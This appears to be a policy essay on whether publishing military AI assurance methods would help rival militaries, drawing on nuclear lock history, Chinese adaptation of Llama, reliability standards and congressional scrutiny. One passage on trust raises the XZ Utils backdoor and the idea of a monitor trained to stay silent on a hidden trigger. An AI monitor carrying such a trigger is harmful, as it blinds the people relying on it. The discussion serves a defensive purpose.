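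The United States was slow to install permissive action links (PALs), the locks it had invented to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, twelve years after Kennedy's crash programme. Installing the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force had set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros, though the Air Force denied it. Since the country that invented the locks was this slow and possibly this careless, a long Soviet delay in adopting them would prove little about whether the information had reached the Soviet Union.

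The disclosures most likely helped Soviet officials who already wanted locks by letting them point out that the Americans thought locks were worth the money. How much they helped is unknown. The disclosures were still a reasonable bet because they did Washington almost no harm. The Soviet Union learned nothing from them that would have helped it attack an American weapon or use its own more effectively in battle.

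### Ding's four cases

Ding examines cases where the United States had a reason to want another nuclear state's weapons to be more secure, and asks whether it shared the technology that would help. He compares the cases by how complex the technology was and whether the two countries' weapons scientists had already worked together.

| Recipient | Technology at issue | Earlier work between laboratories | Result |
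|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | General concept of a coded lock | Little | Shared, largely in public |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Some, but limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Substantial | Shared |

The pattern exists because some knowledge is hard to write down. A specification describes what a device should do, but much of what makes the device work is practical knowledge that engineers gain by building and breaking earlier versions. Passing that knowledge on usually means watching the other side try, spotting mistakes and answering questions. The sender also has to judge which answers would reveal something dangerous. Scientists who have worked together for years are better at both tasks and better placed to persuade their own governments that the risk is manageable.

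### China and the Cox report

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes meetings between American and Chinese nuclear scientists before 1990. Agnew, by then director of Los Alamos, hosted a Chinese delegation there for two days in July 1978. The visitors wanted to hear about nuclear physics, fusion and lasers, and one of them, Yang Fujia, gave a talk on using X-rays to study the surface of a 2,500-year-old Chinese sword. Another delegation heard briefings on reactor safety and safeguards for nuclear materials in April 1979. The laboratory kept its visitors away from classified work.

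The contact that came closest to weapons happened almost by accident. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, a Chinese physicist whom Agnew knew as K.C. Wang asked him about his interests. Agnew said "Defense science," not knowing that Wang had led the experimental side of China's bomb programme. Yang Fujia of Fudan University then invited Agnew, who gave a talk there in 1980. When Yang invited him to return, Agnew accepted on condition that he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he became the first Westerner to visit it. He went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels, and took home pieces of rock core so that American scientists could better interpret the seismic signals from Chinese tests.

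These contacts gave a few people on each side someone to write to, but they fell far short of joint work on warhead security. In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began a formal programme, mostly on protecting and keeping track of nuclear materials. It was only a few years old in 1999, when a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on American nuclear warheads. The accusations ended the laboratories' joint work and any prospect of sharing something as sensitive as an advanced PAL. The investigation also led newspapers to print previously secret details of American warhead design.

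Hecker rejects the belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft, because he thinks it underestimates China's capacity for independent innovation and ignores what cooperation achieved. He writes that by working with the United States, China developed a modern system of nuclear regulation and improved the security of its nuclear materials. Hecker directed Los Alamos for much of the 1990s, so he has a personal stake in this history. But the regulatory system exists, which suggests that a country the United States regards as a rival can learn complex safety practices through long contact, at least on the civilian side.

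The Cox report is a better explanation for why cooperation stopped than for why the United States withheld the devices, because Ding's China case begins in 1990, nine years before the report came out. Early in that period, relations were still suffering from the Tiananmen killings, and the laboratories had no joint programme to build on. The report later made it very hard for them to develop a relationship.

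Some contact did develop later, on less sensitive subjects. Brandt and Hecker write that the Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. The two governments also opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, where NTI held its July 2026 dialogue, one of several meetings since 2018. A state that wanted to share something complicated with China today would start from contacts like these.

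### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried a great deal about who might get hold of them. The United States helped Pakistan with security in other ways but withheld the locks. The two countries' weapons scientists had rarely worked together, which fits Ding's account. The Pakistanis also had reason to fear that a foreign lock would contain hidden access, and the Americans worried about Pakistan's readiness.

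Russia was different because its weapons scientists had already worked with Americans. In 1988 teams from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare ways of verifying a treaty. The directors of the main laboratories visited each other in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, and in December 1994 the governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about warhead safety and security.

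Ding cites a joint project to monitor storage containers as an example of what became possible. In such a system, sensors on a container record whether someone has opened or moved it and whether conditions such as temperature have left the permitted range. A transmitter sends the readings to a monitoring station at set intervals, and the station raises an alarm if a reading shows a problem or a message fails to arrive. Each message also needs a code that proves it came from the right sensor. Without one, a thief could replace the sensor with a recorder that keeps sending normal readings.

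None of these ideas is secret, and a good engineering student could explain them. Installing the system next to a real nuclear weapon or its materials is harder. The host's engineers must satisfy themselves that a radio and a battery are safe there, and that the readings won't reveal what is inside. The foreign engineers may never see the contents, so they have to design for an object that their partners can describe only in part. Each side will refuse some of the other's requests without being free to explain why. The engineers can work through these problems if they trust each other enough not to read every refusal as bad faith, but a published description of the system doesn't help them much.

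### How much weight the theory can bear

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but that is a small sample. Only the Soviet case concerns a simple technology, so the claim that publication spreads general concepts rests entirely on it. The evidence of adoption there is circumstantial, and diplomats, briefed academics and a meeting reinforced the published speech. None of the cases involves a public, complex method and scientists who had never met, which is the situation that matters most to a government considering publishing AI assurance methods.

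The United States was also the sender in all four cases, and French or Soviet officials might have weighed the same risks differently. The United States later helped France with nuclear weapon technology through "negative guidance", in which American experts warned French designers off wrong approaches, but France was an ally. The Soviet Union transferred nuclear technology to China on a large scale in the 1950s, with far more contact than the Americans ever had with Chinese weapons scientists, but the transfer ended when the two governments fell out.

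An alternative explanation for the Pakistan case is legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help a state build nuclear weapons unless the treaty recognizes that state as a nuclear power, and it doesn't recognize Pakistan. American lawyers could reasonably worry that a lock built into a warhead counted as help with the warhead. The treaty recognizes both China and Russia, so it can't explain why their cases differed. American secrecy law could explain part of that difference. It limits what officials may tell any foreign government about weapon design, and the 1994 agreement gave American and Russian scientists an approved way to exchange information that Chinese scientists lacked.

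Politics explains even more of the difference between Russia and China. In 1994 Russia was poor, its government was friendly to Washington, and it was a rival only in a loose sense. Congress had been paying since 1991 to secure the former Soviet arsenal, because Americans worried more that Russian weapons would go missing than that they would work well. Relations with China worsened during the same decade, from the sanctions after Tiananmen to the accusations of espionage. Politics may also have helped create the laboratories' relationships, since American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's explosions in 1988 only because their leaders wanted a treaty. In that case, good relations between governments would explain both the scientific ties and the sharing.

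The devices also differed. A sensor on a container sits outside the weapon and can reveal much less about it than a lock inside. If American officials decided mainly on how much a device could reveal, they might have approved the container project and refused the locks even if the Chinese and Russian laboratories had had identical histories.

China's bomb programme limits how far Ding's theory about complexity applies. Soviet help stopped in the late 1950s, and China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Hecker thinks the break put the programme on a more successful path than continued reliance on Moscow would have. A hydrogen bomb is at least as complex as a lock, so a state can master complex technology with little outside contact if it is determined enough and accepts the consequences of its mistakes. Ding's theory is better read as an account of when one state can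 successfully help another. That may be the right question for safety devices, because a military that puts a huge effort into building a bomb may put very little into a lock.

These doubts weaken the historical evidence more than the practical reasoning. Politics and law can explain why a government permits cooperation, but making the container system work still requires people who can talk to each other. RAND similarly concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Contact over the less technical subjects that RAND prefers might build the trust needed for harder ones, as the Stanford work built on older friendships, although there is no guarantee that governments will use it.

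### Where AI assurance methods would fall on this scale

Ding wrote about nuclear devices, so applying his scale to assurance methods for military AI is an inference. The sample-size formula belongs at the simple end. It is even easier to share through publication than the idea of a coded lock, because a Soviet engineer who heard about the lock still had to design one, while the formula is the whole method. A rule that testers must be independent of builders is just as simple to state, but getting a military to obey it is hard for reasons that no foreign expert could fix, as the American delays over PALs suggest.

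Publication can convey part of what an engineer needs to formally verify a launch controller. The software that checks the proof is public, and a textbook can explain how to use it. Describing the real controller accurately is harder. If an engineer leaves out what happens when the power fails halfway through a code entry, the proof will be correct but the weapon may still arm when it should not. An experienced colleague would probably ask about power failures early on. A published checklist can include that question and others that experts have learned to ask, but it will not cover whatever is unusual about the reader's own system.

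Run-time monitors span much of the scale. Setting an alarm level from a batch of ordinary images takes an afternoon, but connecting the alarm to a ship's weapons is a different kind of job. If the monitor needs 200 milliseconds to process an image and the fire-control system acts after 100, the alarm will always come too late, even if the monitor passed every test on its own. Fixing this means changing the weapon's timing, retraining the crew, or giving the monitor authority to hold fire, and each change can create new failures.

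The PAL for AI that Jason Matheny called for would be at the complex end. Like the PALs of the 1990s, it would have to resist someone who captured an autonomous weapon and had time to take it apart, so it would need to be built into the hardware. A government could publish the principle, but it would be wary of publishing its own design, and a rival would be wary of using that design.

Software weakens the comparison with nuclear locks in one respect, because a publisher in 1962 could only describe a device, while today it can release a working tool. A foreign tester can download a test harness, run it, change it and see what breaks, without the explanations that its engineers would once have had to give in person. Publication can therefore transfer even a complicated tool if the tool works on its own. It is still a poor way to share how to fit a method into a particular weapon, because that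 work depends on facts about the weapon that its owner won't share.

Ding's distinction helps a publisher predict whether readers could use a method on their own, but not whether it is safe to publish. For example, the fact that a classifier fails at dusk is simple information, but a rival could exploit it.

There is also less chance with AI of following publication with conversation, as the Americans did in 1963. For complex methods, the repeated contact that Ding describes would mean Americans helping foreign engineers with a weapon, which the ITAR treats as a defense service. An author who hopes for readers in the PLA should therefore choose methods that readers can implement without help, and cover the questions a colleague would have asked.

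## Reach: who reads and uses published assurance methods

A published test method improves a rival's weapons only if it goes through access, absorption and adoption. Access means that engineers there obtain the text or code and are free to use it. Absorption means that they can apply it correctly to their own system. Adoption means that commanders have the authority to hold back a system that fails and make passing the test a condition of fielding.

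Suppose, purely for illustration, that a handbook reaches 90 percent of the organizations that test AI for a rival's military. Half of those that have it can apply it, and commanders enforce it in 30 percent of those that can. The share of organizations where the handbook changes what gets fielded is then:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135

Of 20 such organizations, 18 would have the handbook, nine could use it, and fewer than three would stop a weapon that failed testing. Giving all 20 a copy would raise the share that would stop such a weapon only from 13.5% to 15%, while full adoption by those able to use the handbook would raise it to 45%. Adoption limits the result most, but in this example it is also the step that a foreign publisher can influence least, and download counts don't measure it.

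### Access

China has collected foreign science and technology systematically since the 1950s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 100,000 people do this work and says that they turn to open sources first. Huo and Wang's *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (1991) is a textbook for defense specialists. Its bibliography includes a 1979 training text on the Pentagon's technical reports and a 1984 work on how to look up US military standards.

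At least one of those standards is easy to find in China today. A Chinese research institute's online repository holds the Department of Defense's *Reliability Testing for Engineering Development, Qualification, and Production* (1986), which the department approved for unlimited public release. The copy bears the stamp of a commercial supplier of standards.

Newer evidence on AI safety writing concerns general readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on the risks of advanced AI. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible there, and two of them probably drew more than a million readers each through Chinese coverage. Most of the coverage was neutral, but state-affiliated outlets and institutes gave the essays little attention. The study did not look at military readers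 or test methods, and technical papers on such methods spread less easily than dramatic essays about superintelligence.

Only 43 percent of the Chinese sources in the study mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Editors would have less reason to cut or avoid a test handbook that named no adversary.

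Access is therefore probably the easiest step for China's large military institutes. The remaining difficulty is noticing one useful document among thousands. American diplomats solved this problem in 1962 by pointing Soviet officials to McNaughton's speech. None of these sources measures access in Russia.

### Absorption

The best-documented cases of Chinese defense institutes using open Western AI involve models rather than tests. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military assistant called ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper. They built it by further training Llama 2 13B, a language model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, for military use. The Decoder reported that the extra training data consisted of 100,000 records of military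 conversations.

Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, found two similar projects at state arms companies. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while other software made the second-by-second adjustments. In simulation, this raised the scores for their jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 percent. A team at NORINCO, which makes weapons for the army, studied using Llama 2 to make decisions for simulated troops in training exercises. These institutes published their work within about a year of Meta releasing Llama 2 in July 2023.

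These were papers and demonstrations, and nobody has shown publicly that the PLA fielded any of the systems. Tom's Hardware noted that the ChatBIT paper did not say whether anyone had used the model in the field. Tom's Hardware also reported that ChatBIT reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, but Cheung attributes that figure to Vicuna-13B, the open model that the Chinese team used for comparison, so it is poor evidence of ChatBIT's quality.

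Cheung reports that ChatBIT outscored Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. They do not measure whether the answer is true. If the reference is "the bridge is safe for tanks", the answer "the bridge is not safe for tanks" contains every word of it, so it gets full marks on ROUGE's simplest recall measure. ChatBIT's developers also compared some individual answers, and they may have run stricter tests that they did not publish. Still, the public record shows that the institute could adapt a foreign model quickly, and gives little sign that it had taken up foreign methods for checking one.

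Chinese defense experts say they want better methods for testing military AI. A 2024 report by Sam Bresnick of CSET analysed 59 of their papers from 2020 to 2022. Several authors complained that China lacked standards for testing AI-enabled weapons, and some wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Others summarized publicly reported American tests of such systems, so at least some of the intended readers of published methods already follow this kind of material. Bresnick cautions that many of the authors were outside the PLA, and that anyone who knew its most advanced work would be unlikely to discuss it in public.

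A lack of data can keep readers from using a published method, and publishers cannot fix that. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. A Chinese tester could read the statistics handbook and work out that the classifier needs 2,995 independent images, but have only a few hundred that resemble wartime conditions. The handbook would then mainly help the tester see how weak the evidence is.

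Readers also can't question a document. In *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed*, a chapter of their textbook, Huo and Wang rank documents below both conversation and physical samples for how easily people can put the knowledge to use. Documents cost little and travel widely, but a speaker can clear up misunderstandings and often adds details left out of papers. Ding's theory that complex technology needs repeated contact rests on much the same observation. Open-source software falls in between, because engineers can take it apart like a captured sample, though its developers may not answer questions.

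### Adoption

The one good example of the PLA writing a foreign testing practice into its own rules concerns hardware. The foreword to the PLA General Armaments Department's *Reliability testing for qualification and production acceptance* (2009) says that the drafters modified some of the standard's contents according to the US Military's *MIL-HDBK-781 Revision A* (1996), a handbook of methods and plans for testing reliability. The department oversaw the PLA's weapons at the time, and the standard covers equipment on the ground, on ships and submarines, in aircraft, and on air-launched weapons.

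The Chinese standard deals with the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time that equipment runs before it breaks down. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant average rate, so equipment with an MTBF of θ has a chance of e^(−T/θ) of running for T hours without one. Suppose a radio must have an MTBF of at least 100 hours, and testers want no more than a 5 percent chance of accepting one that only just misses this. If they allow no failures, the test must last:

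T ≥ 100 × ln(20) ≈ 300 hours

The requirement is again about three times the limit, as with the classifier's 3,000 images, because the mathematics is almost the same. For many years, PLA testers have therefore had most of the statistics needed for the AI case, although for radios rather than neural networks.

Under the standard, qualification tests should preferably take place in an accredited laboratory independent of the contractor. If that isn't possible, a qualified laboratory must supervise the contractor's own tests. The foreword does not identify which passages came from the American handbook, so this rule may be China's own. A written rule doesn't prove that commanders reject equipment that fails, but it is a much bigger step than an engineer reading a foreign manual.

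American reliability testing methods reached China through teaching as well as publication. In 1983 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization sent an American consultant, Abe Okun, to teach at an electronics testing institute in Guangzhou. Okun's *Qualification and Surveillance Laboratory for Consumer Electronic Products* describes lectures of up to three hours each morning and three to four hours of questions each afternoon. A month in advance, the institute had sent him 19 questions, including how Americans evaluated the failure rates of components. He brought US military standards and handbooks under a State Department licence.

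Forty-two regular students attended the seminar, including staff from provincial testing stations and factories. The institute's project concerned consumer electronics, and nothing shows that the seminar led to the PLA standard, first published seven years later. Still, Chinese engineers once had American experts to explain this kind of material to them. Anyone offering the same course on weapons testing today would face the ITAR's policy of denial.

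There is no public evidence of adoption for AI. The Chinese experts in the Track 2 dialogue accepted 22 testing practices, but they did not speak for the PLA. The papers that Bresnick analysed call for new standards, and his account of them identifies no foreign AI testing standard that the PLA has adopted. The PLA's purchasing documents might be a better place to look, because a commander who takes a test seriously has reason to write it into the contract. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI in every domain of warfare. A request that required suppliers to demonstrate a false-alarm rate with a stated level of confidence would be much stronger evidence of adoption than download counts.

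### Allies, small militaries and armed groups

A published handbook is available to everyone, not just the one rival that a bilateral deal would help. Close allies gain least because the United States can usually license direct help to them. Small militaries may gain most, particularly those that buy AI-enabled weapons but have no testing organization of their own. A navy that buys a ship classifier could use a public test harness to check whether the seller's false-alarm rate holds on images from its own waters.

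If enough buyers asked for test results, Chinese arms exporters would have a commercial reason to test properly, whatever the PLA required. This is speculative, because buyers may care more about price and delivery dates.

Civil industry is an even larger audience. In *An Entwined AI Future*, written for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Fox (2020) expects Americans to use Chinese-made AI and Chinese consumers to use American AI. Each group would then need to know how the other country tested its AI. She favors sharing test methods and performance standards for weapons as well as commercial products, but protecting the results of military tests, many of the testing processes, and methods for detecting training data that an enemy has secretly altered.

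Civil standards might also reach the military indirectly. CNAS lists 22 practices, one of which is for governments to coordinate military AI testing with civilian standards and tools. AI Frontiers cites research by Matt Sheehan suggesting that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates about AI and bring ideas from them into regulation. China's civil regulators don't decide what the PLA deploys, so civil standards would probably influence the military slowly, through engineers who move between civil and military projects.

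Armed groups can also read published assurance methods. The argument for helping a rival state assumes that it wants to avoid accidents, which is a poor assumption about a group that deliberately attacks civilians. If such a group makes its drones more reliable, more of its attacks succeed. Most assurance methods would help it little, because a group with a dozen modified commercial drones doesn't run acceptance trials. Robustness training would be more useful to it, which is another reason to be careful about publishing that method. Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study also worry about terrorists obtaining AI-enabled equipment, so Beijing might share the concern.

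A publisher can't choose who reads its work after releasing it. Meta's licence forbids military use of Llama, but The Decoder observed that the company has little control over a model running on servers in other countries. Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers". A government that shares a method through a bilateral programme can't take it back, but it can stop sending updates or answering questions if relations worsen. If it publishes the method, it can withhold later versions from a rival only by withholding them from everyone.

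Mistakes spread in the same way. If a popular test harness counted repeated images of one vehicle as independent, testers in several countries would overstate the reliability of their weapons, and correcting the public version would not fix the copies they had already installed. Old versions can survive for a long time. The 1986 standard is still in the Chinese repository, although the American handbook has replaced it.

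### Whether the rival would have found the method anyway

Publishing a method may change little if the engineers able to apply it could also have invented it. This is largely true of the sample-size formula, because the PLA's own reliability standard already uses almost the same mathematics. It is less true of a tested harness or a list of mistakes learned from experience, which take time to produce even when nothing in them is secret.

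The benefit in those cases is the time the rival saves. If a rival fields ten AI systems a year and would have developed the method itself in two years, publication could affect at most 20 systems. At the illustrative reach of 0.135, with systems spread evenly among the testing organizations, it would affect about three. If the rival would have needed ten years, it would affect about 14. A publisher should therefore prefer methods that rivals are slow to develop, unless those methods would also save rivals time in building better weapons.

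China issued the first edition of its hardware reliability standard in 1990, six years before the American handbook appeared, but its drafters still drew on the handbook in 2009. This suggests that a capable military can benefit from foreign guidance, but that 13 years can pass before the guidance appears in its rules. PLA engineers may have used the handbook informally much earlier.

Publication can also give both sides a common vocabulary. The Chinese standard and American reliability engineers both use "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting equipment that is too unreliable and "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting good equipment. The classifier's 2,995-image test has a consumer's risk of 5 percent and, for a classifier twice as good as required, a producer's risk of about 78 percent. A Chinese reliability engineer would understand those figures without any explanation of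 American procedures.

The shared terms would be useful after an accident. If Beijing said that a naval drone had passed its trials, Washington could ask what failure rate the trials had ruled out, at what consumer's risk, and in what conditions. The answers might be false, but the two governments would at least be discussing the same quantities. Either military can start using the terms without waiting for the other, and neither has to reveal its results in peacetime.

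## Deniability: who can disown the transfer, and before whom

Deniability is a party's ability to disown a transfer, or its purpose, before a given audience. It differs from secrecy, which keeps the audience from learning that anything happened. When a government publishes a test handbook, anyone can see the text, the date and usually the funder, so the government can deny only that it hoped the PLA would use the handbook.

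The reader can deny more than the publisher can. A Chinese institute that downloads the handbook can deny having received anything, since outsiders rarely see who reads a public file. The American official may have to answer to Congress, the press, allies and Beijing, while the Chinese engineer may have to explain to his own superiors why he is using an enemy's method.

### Congress and the press

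The political argument for publishing is that officials suffer politically for what looks like aid to an enemy, whether or not it helps the enemy much, and a publication doesn't look like aid because it goes to everyone. Publishing a method should therefore do an official less harm than handing it over.

The Cox report supports the first premise, since its accusations ended laboratory cooperation that mostly concerned protecting nuclear materials. The second premise looks weaker after two years of congressional inquiries into open research. In September 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused China of exploiting openly published, federally funded American research to advance its military. A year later, the committee's *Fox in the Henhouse* counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese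 collaborators. Over 700 of them involved institutions tied to China's defense industry. The committee's *Containment Breach* counted about 4,350 such papers for the Energy Department over the same two years, about 2,200 of them with ties to China's defense industry.

Publication leaves a public record that a secret programme would not. Scientific papers list their authors, employers and grants, so investigators can easily search for names in a commercial database. In 2026 lawmakers wrote to NASA and the FBI about a paper whose authors were all from Stanford or Chinese institutions. Their evidence included the paper's own thanks to NASA for funding, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research*.

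One case in *Fox in the Henhouse* comes close to military AI assurance. American researchers wrote a paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University on detecting Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices under uncertainty. A US Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" helped pay for it. The committee argued that the mathematics had direct uses in autonomous systems and electronic warfare. That is true of the model in general, but also of much other mathematics, and the committee didn't show that the paper had improved a Chinese weapon. It would be at least as easy to argue that a paper on sample sizes for testing target classifiers had direct military uses.

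Obeying the law didn't protect the sponsors much from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee suspected a breach of law in the Navy-funded case, because NASA had also contributed and Congress restricts NASA's work with China. But its main complaint was that Pentagon rules allowed so much of this work. The Independent reported that some defense officials replied that research should stay open if it was "neither controlled nor classified". A programme manager who published assurance methods would probably give the same defense, which the committee has already rejected. It argued in *From Ph.D. to PLA* that calling research fundamental only makes it easier to exploit.

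James Cangialosi, who directed the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, shared the committee's suspicion. He said that foreign adversaries were exploiting the openness of American universities, according to FOX 21's *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*.

In December 2025 Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, ordered damage assessments of selected cases from the House Select Committee on China's reports (The Tribune, *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations*). In March 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, demanded that the National Science Foundation pause funding to two universities, even though both were being paid to run the foundation's research-security programme (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding for Texas A&M*, 2026).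 In August, House committees counted 140 papers by Harvard researchers with Chinese universities, including at least one with close defense ties (Fredly, *House committees detail Harvard ties with Chinese entities*, 2026).

All of these counts cover only joint work, so a Pentagon handbook with only American authors would not appear in any of them, however many PLA officers read it. The remedies also focus on joint work. The Pentagon barred fundamental-research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, and the SIRA Act, which Moolenaar urged Congress to pass in October 2026, would restrict federally funded collaborations with listed organizations, according to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*. Neither measure stops an American agency from posting a document that Chinese engineers can read.

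The second premise therefore holds better for a handbook than for a co-authored paper or a workshop. This is awkward for a government that wants to share complicated methods, because the formats that convey the most know-how also produce lists of Chinese names that an investigator can count.

The handbook could also lose its advantage if its purpose became known. Congress has been criticizing officials for failing to notice that open research might help China, but it has not yet had to respond to officials who knew this and welcomed it. A memo telling security reviewers that the handbook was intended for PLA readers would change the accusation from carelessness to intent.

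Officials are best protected when they have other reasons for publishing that are true and sufficient on their own. If American testers, allied forces and civil industry all need a handbook, the Pentagon would probably have published it anyway, and an official can defend it without hiding much. That defense fails if the Pentagon translates the handbook into Chinese and fills it with examples of Chinese ships.

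### Allies

Allies can object that a state is helping a common rival, or that it is giving another country help they want themselves. The second objection worried the Nixon administration when it secretly helped France with nuclear missiles and safety. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the administration very likely kept the aid secret in large part to keep other allies from asking for the same. The director of the US arms control agency also warned that the aid could damage relations with West Germany.

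The United States kept its nuclear cooperation with France secret from some allies but not others. When the British defense minister, Denis Healey, asked in 1969 whether Nixon and President de Gaulle had discussed military cooperation, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied it. He and Healey agreed to tell each other if the French asked for nuclear help. The United States later agreed with France that neither would tell third parties about their talks on nuclear safety, but kept the British informed anyway.

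A publisher avoids most of this. Every ally can download the handbook on the same day as the PLA, so nobody is left out or has to keep a promise of silence. Allies could still complain that the publisher had helped a common rival. If Japan came to believe that an American publication had made Chinese missiles more accurate, it would take little comfort in being able to read it too. Showing the ally the draft beforehand and removing whatever concerned it would be safer than relying on deniability, since a government that trusts the publisher with its defense will resent learning the purpose from a newspaper.

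### Beijing and the engineers who would use the method

Beijing could see an American safety handbook as help or as a trick. A handbook that urges commanders to hold back unproven weapons could look like an attempt to slow the PLA down. An American denial would do little to reassure Beijing, which can't see the real purpose. Better evidence is that American testers use the same text, though outsiders can check this only in part.

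Devices raise a sharper fear because they can contain hidden access. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, quoted a *New York Times* report that Pakistani officials suspected American locks of containing a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their warheads. Some American officials worried instead that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Both fears arise because the lock is built into the weapon. Pakistan couldn't be sure what was inside a lock without taking it apart, and the more thoroughly it did so, the more it would learn about American weapons.

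A Chinese laboratory that downloads a published test harness can check it without trusting any American. It can read the source code, build the program itself, and run it on a computer with no network connection, so that the program can't send images to anyone. It can also check the results against a case with a known answer. A simulated classifier that wrongly flags exactly one vehicle in 1,000, at random, should get through 2,995 trials without a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. If the laboratory simulates the whole test 1,000 times, it should see about 50 passes, give or take about 14. If it sees 100, something is wrong with the harness.

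Inspection doesn't remove the fear completely, because a fault that appears only with one unusual input would go unnoticed in the simulation. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program, had hidden a backdoor in its released files. He found it partly because logins had become slightly slower. Trained networks are even harder to inspect. Someone could train a run-time monitor to stay silent whenever an image contained a particular pattern, and nobody could see this by reading its millions of weights. A publisher who wants a rival to use its monitoring method should therefore release the training recipe and let the rival train its own monitor. Mathematics raises the least suspicion, because a reader can work through the formula by hand.

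The recipient's pride and politics also matter. Thomas Fingar, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, said that China would "never take it from us, but can we let them steal it". A Chinese official who accepted American help would look dependent and perhaps naive, but he could use methods his own engineers had found for themselves without that stigma.

Publication is a lawful way to let a rival take something without being given it. A rival may be less interested in a free handbook than in a stolen document, which looks valuable because someone tried to protect it. But letting a rival steal a document would give the rival good reason to suspect sabotage and would expose the official who arranged the theft to a charge of espionage.

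Fingar's remark probably applies more to gifts than to American ideas in general. The PLA's 2009 reliability standard names the American handbook in its foreword, and the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT openly said that they had used Meta's Llama. Relations were better in 2009, and a method advertised as American help for the PLA might be harder to cite than an ordinary engineering handbook. Still, these examples suggest that Chinese engineers don't always need deniability when they choose the material themselves, and the American publisher may need it more than they do.

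### Negative guidance to France and secret aid to Pakistan

American officials have tried other ways around legal limits on helping with foreign nuclear weapons. One was "negative guidance" to France. The Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer of weapon design information, so instead of giving the French a design, American officials looked at what the French were doing and told them whether they were on the right track. Kissinger thought this didn't need Congress's consent. Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, compares the method to twenty questions.

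The legal distinction between answering questions about a design and describing one was thin. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of designs left to consider, so ten answers can pick out one design from 1,024, and twenty can pick out one from more than a million. A French team that asked good questions could have reached a design without the Americans ever describing it. Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told the French in 1975 that the Act was an obstacle even to such indirect help.

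How much negative guidance the French received is still uncertain. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the programme in 1989 after interviewing more than 100 former officials, said that American officials had provided it. Documents released since confirm that the French defense minister asked for it in 1973, but they don't show whether or when the White House approved it. Ullman's sources admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told French colleagues over meals once they had permission to talk.

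Negative guidance would be a poor model for AI assurance because even telling PLA testers that their 300 images were too few would be a defense service under the ITAR.

The secrecy also depended on the French, who told Pentagon officials about some of their private discussions with the White House, to Sonnenfeldt's alarm. A publisher makes no private arrangement with the recipient, so the recipient has none to reveal.

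When American help to the French nuclear programme became public, both governments admitted it and argued about what it meant. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that France stressed its nuclear force's continued independence, while American officials said they had broken no law. A government that publishes safety methods starts from roughly this position, since everyone knows what it released and the dispute is about why it did so.

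The aid to Pakistan was closer to ordinary secrecy. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The NZ Herald, carrying the *New York Times* account, reported that officials had hidden the money in secret parts of the federal budget and spent it on training Pakistani staff in the United States and on a training centre that was still far from operational. A former official said of the programme that "you are never sure what you really accomplished." Its managers had the same problem as a publisher in finding out whether anyone uses the method.

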